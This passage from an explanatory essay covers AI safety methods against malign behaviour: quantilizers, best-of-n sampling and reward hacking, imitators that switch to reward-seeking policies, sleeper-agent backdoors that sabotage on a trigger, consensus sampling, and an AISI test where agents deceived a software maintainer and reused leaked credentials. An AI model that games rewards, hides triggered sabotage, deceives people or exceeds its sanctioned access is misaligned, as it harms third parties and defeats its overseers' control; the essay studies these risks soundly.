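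Suppose one hypothesis is that engineers built the factory's AI, and another is that aliens are simulating the factory to manipulate it. The engineers are precursors in both hypotheses. The aliens are also precursors in the second, because they could have chosen not to run the simulation. The system therefore discards the second hypothesis, even if it has predicted all the data perfectly.

The method depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory, which has two unusual features. One is that the agent can use a set of probability distributions when it does not know enough to choose one. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan gives the example of an agent that expects every odd-numbered bit in a sequence to be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If two-thirds of those bits are 0, an ordinary prior that contains only the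 fifty-fifty case excludes the truth, but a set of distributions can still include it.

The other feature is physicalism, which means that a hypothesis describes which computations the universe is running, not only what the agent will see. The agent then has no special place in its own theory of the world. This matters for malign hypotheses because an ordinary agent's beliefs are about its own observations, so an influential agent has more reason than an obscure one to suspect that someone is simulating it.

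Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, develops the idea into a scheme called Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation by Kosoy. The AI identifies its user by the close two-way influence between them when it starts up. It discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one, infers the user's goals from the remaining hypotheses, and pursues those goals.

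Kosoy's case against daemons in this scheme relies on an unproved conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar assumptions and share most of their evidence. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob, who works beside her. Someone who simulates Alice's life must also simulate Bob, so if both are physicalists, they should take the possibility that they are in a simulation about equally seriously. If the AI and its user agree in the same way, the AI should not adopt a malign hypothesis that the user would reject.

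The simulators might need only a copy of the user that is too crude for the AI to recognise. Kosoy suggests that the AI could learn to recognise crude copies too. It is also unclear whether humans reason as physicalist agents, and whether the AI's starting assumptions would be close enough to theirs. The earlier version, with precursors, needed a reliable way to classify agents as benign or malign, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for building one.

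If the scheme worked, it would deal with both kinds of daemon. A malign hypothesis could not recommend a dangerous program for the external computer, because the system would already have discarded it. For other schemes, Kosoy said she knew of only two methods against non-Cartesian daemons: quantilizing actions on the external computer, and homomorphic encryption, which runs a program in encrypted form and so should make it hard for a daemon to control what the hardware does.

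In a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy later suggested slightly randomising the code that the system runs each time, which she said "might be related to quantilization". Randomising might work because an attack on hardware often depends on the exact arrangement of instructions and memory, which small changes can disrupt. She gives no bound, and changing the code of one chosen program differs from drawing a program from a trusted distribution.

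Kosoy's more recent comments put less emphasis on limiting optimisation. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she considers an "atheist prior" that would exclude the possibility of simulation from the start. Building it would require knowing which simple universes produce intelligent life, what that life wants and what resources it has, and she thinks using this knowledge to build the prior might be very difficult in practice. She also says aligning a full superintelligence, through Physicalist Superimitation or something similar, now seems easier to her than aligning a restricted AI that only helps people carry out a decisive act.

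## Sampling from a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model is the closest thing designers have to a ready-made base distribution. If the factory's designer prompts it repeatedly for a plan to cut the energy bill, it produces different plans, with probabilities it learned mostly from human text. The designer can use best-of-n sampling, for instance by drawing 100 plans and keeping the one scored highest by a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer.

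The "Pro" versions of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n sampling, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so any daemon must already be in the language model or the reward model, unless one of the plans builds it.

### Best-of-n and the matching quantilizer

Best-of-n can return an output from a set X only if it draws one. Each draw lands in X with probability D(X), so

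P(best-of-n returns a member of X) ≤ 1 − (1 − D(X))ⁿ ≤ nD(X).

The last expression is the bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It holds for any rule that returns one of the n draws, so it still holds if a daemon controls the reward model.

Within that bound, best-of-n and quantilization distribute their choices differently. An output's percentile by score, u, runs from 0 to 1. As *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) explains, all n draws fall at or below u with probability uⁿ, so the percentile of the best draw has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by this density. For n = 100, the density is 100 at the top, about 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. Best-of-100 therefore takes only 63 per cent of its answers from the top 1 per cent, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all of them from there.

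If the harmful outputs outscore all the others, the chances of choosing one are as follows.

| Base probability of a harmful output | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | 100% |

Best-of-n is slightly safer here because it sometimes draws no harmful outputs. It is less safe than the quantilizer if the harmful outputs score a little lower. If they fall between the 98th and 99th percentiles, best-of-100 returns one 23 per cent of the time and the quantilizer never does.

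A designer can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 1,000 plans and picking one at random from the best ten. On average, 1,000 × D(X) of the draws are in X, and each has at most a one in ten chance of selection, so the total chance is at most 100 × D(X). This is the same bound as for best-of-100, but it takes ten times as many draws. The designer should also score complete plans, because selecting each sentence separately would multiply the bound, as selecting each step of a long task does.

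### What happens when the reward model is wrong

As n grows, best-of-n approaches pure maximisation of the reward model's score, although *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) notes that it works remarkably well even when n is small. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how far its answers can fall short of a better policy's. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) on answers drawn from the language model, and R the highest possible reward. Let C measure how rare the better policy's answers are in the language model. Ignoring constant factors, the shortfall in true reward is at most

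R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²).

The first term shrinks with more draws because they are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because more draws are also more likely to include an answer whose reward score is badly wrong. The second term follows from the factor-of-n bound. Squared error is never negative, so its average over the selected answers is at most n times its average over all answers. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1 doesn't rule out worthless answers.

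Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall really does grow this way in some problems. Even with the best choice of n, it can be proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves ε. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer y a probability of roughly

D(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where r(y) is the reward model's score, λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls caution. No answer becomes more than about R/β times as likely as before, so with R = 1 and β = 0.01 the method has about the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Extra draws only make the approximation more accurate, whereas in best-of-n they raise the cap.

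They compared the methods by using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer mathematics and chemistry questions. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws, and the pessimistic method had the same limit and the best value of β for each test. These are some of the percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single draw:

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
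| GSM8K | ARMO, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | OASST | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| MMLU | ARMO | +16.2 | +21.1 |
| MATH (advanced maths) | OASST | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| MATH | ARMO | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weak reward model, heavy selection on GSM8K did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which Huang and colleagues suspect is because the answers are simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in that case.

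In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that the average true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. They call the last pattern reward hacking.

A simple example shows the same pattern. Suppose the plans between the 90th and 99th percentiles are good, those below are useless, and the top 1 per cent have gamed the score. Best-of-n then returns a good plan with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. This is 56 per cent at n = 10, peaks at 71 per cent at n = 25, and falls to 37 per cent at n = 100 and under 1 per cent at n = 500. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a good plan 90 per cent of the time, with a cap of 10 compared with 25 for best-of-n at its peak. At q = 0.01 it returns only plans that gamed the score.

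Khalaf and colleagues find the peak with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It requires the proxy score and the true reward for a sample of answers, and solves for the setting at which more optimisation stops improving the average true reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that picks randomly among the n draws but favours those with high scores. HedgeTune can tune this method too, and the factor-of-n bound also covers it because it returns one of its n draws.

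One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was wrong only for the top 5 per cent. Once n reached about 50, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Other experiments used small proxy reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with 25 per cent of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between people. With some of these proxies, the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning avoided the fall. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

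Tuning n this way would do little to prevent daemons. It requires the true reward, which nobody can measure for a plan whose harm appears only later. It also optimises an average, and a rare disaster may be missing from the sample. If one answer in a million builds a daemon, a sample of 12,600 answers (the number per prompt in their data) will contain no such answer about 99 per cent of the time.

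### Where does a human-like distribution come from?

All these ceilings depend on how often the language model produces harmful outputs by itself. People may rarely produce such outputs, but a designer cannot sample directly from human behaviour and has to learn it from records. A language model's records include malware, fraud and fiction about rogue machines. Developers usually then apply reinforcement learning, which moves the model further from the people it imitated.

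Selecting the records carefully would not remove the whole problem. Training penalises a predictor heavily for giving low probability to something people did, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never disable a certain alarm, and their imitator does so one time in 1,000. The KL divergence of the imitator from the people, measured on what people do, is only 0.001 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may disable the alarm one time in ten. That rate is within the 1/q bound relative to the imitator, but it exceeds any multiple of the human rate, which is zero.

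Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a nearly ideal imitator would still have this flaw. They study an agent that maximises reward under a KL limit, and call quantilization a closely related approach. Their imitator is Bayesian and starts from the Solomonoff prior, so it favours hypotheses with short programs.

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and an event that has never happened before.
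2. Write a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts that people will switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers a description of the event, the reward and a search for the policy. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
4. Both hypotheses have predicted everything so far equally well, so the evidence cannot change this ratio.
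5. When the event happens, the imitator gives at least roughly 2^−Δ of its probability to the switch, even if the people it imitates would never make it.

An agent can wait for such an event and then follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its lifetime, with a KL divergence of about Δ bits in total. This policy is disastrous if near-maximal reward requires seizing control of the reward signal.

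For a quantilizer, the share 2^−Δ is a base probability. If Δ were 20, a quantilizer choosing one complete policy with q = 0.01 would switch at most about one time in 10,000, but with q at one in a million it could switch nearly every time. The real Δ must include a program for planning, so it is probably much larger than 20, which favours the quantilizer. If Δ is 200, an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can switch about 7 per cent of the time, while a quantilizer with the same maximum divergence (q of about one in 22,000) switches less than one time in 10⁵⁵.

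More human data would help very slowly. Longer records rule out more of the simple events that could trigger a switch, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by the language model Mixtral. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and it had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to Mixtral. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which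 earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since silence is easy to predict once it has begun. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time.

Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations respond with repeated silence even that often. They infer that Mixtral gives the behaviour a higher probability than people would. Silence was simple, but not because it was optimal, so the experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent also had no hidden aims and only exploited a bad reward.

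### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps the most credible hypotheses about human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the probability that people disable the alarm is 0.2, 0.1 and 0 under three hypotheses, averaging them equally gives 0.1, but the cautious imitator gives 0. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

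As long as the true description of the people is among the hypotheses it keeps, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would. A quantilizer that uses it as a base distribution, with "ask for help" as one of the options, therefore satisfies

Q(X) ≤ D(X)/q ≤ H(X)/q,

where H(X) is now the true human probability of a harmful action. This closes the gap between imitation and human behaviour, at least in theory. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two co-authors also shows that requests for help become rare, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time.

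Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Several trained networks might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. If every network makes the same mistake about people, the minimum contains that mistake too.

### A policy that waits for a trigger

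Like the switching hypotheses in this argument, a trained network can behave normally until a particular event. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, summarised in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then pursue a harmful objective. The behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training (practice on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

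The contextual triggers in *Conditional misalignment*, by contrast, were a side effect of common interventions. Neither study shows that pretraining by itself produces a daemon.

A language model has a different base distribution for every prompt, so the bound for a prompt x is

Q(X | x) ≤ D(X | x)/q.

Suppose the factory's model writes safe control software unless the prompt mentions a certain turbine, as one prompt in a million does. Over all prompts, its rate of sabotage is one in a million. For a prompt about the turbine, the rate is close to 1, so the ceiling is 1 at every value of q. If the model always writes sabotaged code for that prompt, all 100 samples contain it, and even a perfectly accurate reward model has no safe sample to choose.

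If the model writes safe code 1 per cent of the time despite the trigger, 100 draws have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one safe program. The designer still needs a reward model that scores safe programs above unsafe ones. Raising q doesn't help, because at q = 1 the quantilizer copies the model and sabotages the turbine 99 per cent of the time.

Selection does not make the turbine appear in more prompts, so the overall rate of sabotage stays near one in a million. That low rate offers little protection if a single act of sabotage is a disaster, if an attacker can write the prompt, or if the trigger is a date that every copy of the model encounters on the same day. Sampling the model beforehand wouldn't reveal the problem, because a million safe answers to prompts about heating give very little evidence of what the model does when someone mentions the turbine.

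### A measured rate from the AI Security Institute

The base rate of bad behaviour can be substantial even without a secret trigger. In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times across seven leading models. It gave the agents live internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real targets outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected.

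Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. If a quantilizer used complete runs like these as its base distribution, its limits would be:

| q | Ceiling on the chance of an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.08 | 100%, so no limit |

The true rate at q = 0.1 would reach 82 per cent only if the runs with unsanctioned actions scored higher than the others. Best-of-10 could return such a run at most 57 per cent of the time. The 8.2 per cent is also an average across models, and the rate was probably far higher for some than for others, since 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI recorded came from Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The average applies only to these unusual test conditions and doesn't estimate how often the released products misbehave.

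AISI did not show that these agents were daemons. Nobody had told them to deceive people, but Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that the deception appeared while an agent kept looking for ways to complete its assigned task. That resembles specification gaming more than pursuing a separate aim. The bound covers unsanctioned actions whatever their cause, but it is too weak to help when they are this common.

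The incident also shows a difficulty with sampling agents. Discarding a run does not undo what the agent did on the internet, whereas a discarded answer usually has no effect. If each run has an 8.2 per cent chance of including an unsanctioned action, ten runs have a 57 per cent chance of including at least one, even if the designer then selects a harmless run. The runs may not be independent either. One of AISI's agents left account credentials that agents in later runs found and used. Once an earlier run can change what later ones do, the original base rate no longer applies to the later runs. Best-of-n for agents therefore needs a sealed environment that the designer resets after every run.

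### Consensus sampling

A trigger in one model is less dangerous if other models have to agree to its output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, turn this idea into an algorithm that draws on k models, of which the designer believes at least s are safe without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates how likely each of the k models was to produce that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

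(average of the s smallest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose the designer uses three models with s = 2, and one always writes a particular sabotaged program for the turbine. The other two would each write that program one time in a million. The algorithm draws the program in about one round in three but accepts only about three in a million of those draws, so it outputs the program in about one round in a million. Over ten rounds, the chance that it outputs the program is at most one in 100,000.

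The general proof is short. In any round, the chance of outputting a particular answer equals the average of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Adding up the unsafe answers and the rounds gives

P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

Like 1/q, the number of rounds multiplies the risk in the bound, but here that risk comes from the safest models, so a trigger in one of three models no longer makes the bound useless. The designer can add selection by drawing 100 consensus samples and keeping the best. This multiplies the bound by another 100, to one in 1,000 in the turbine example.

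The algorithm also limits how much information a compromised model can leak through a single answer. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's influence on an answer amounts to choosing a number from 1 to R + 1, which carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 3 bits for R = 7. Repeated answers can leak more.

One experiment tested consensus sampling on images with hidden messages. For each of 30 prompts, two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, though with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four.

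Kalai and colleagues say the test was easy. The two safe sources used the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third gave almost all its probability to its own images. With three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 between the safe ones limits the chance of abstaining to 0.9^R after R rounds, or 35 per cent after ten. Separately developed language models may overlap very little on the exact wording of a long answer. The overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, and the algorithm then abstains almost every time. It works better for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers.

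The algorithm in a follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), flips a coin after R failed rounds and either abstains or returns one of the candidates it rejected. The proof above doesn't cover the returned candidates, because a rejected candidate may have come from an unsafe model.

The calculated probabilities must also be correct, because a daemon that could corrupt the calculation would defeat the method. If a compromised model always writes the sabotaged program but the program's calculated probability is only one in a million, all three calculated probabilities match and the algorithm accepts the program.

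For daemons, the most doubtful assumption is that enough of the models are safe. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, which may be difficult if separate companies train them. But a daemon can arise in training without an attacker, and companies that use similar data and methods might all produce similar daemons. Kalai and colleagues would like to engineer more overlap between models so that the algorithm abstains less. Training the models in more similar ways could increase the overlap, but would also make them more likely to share a daemon.
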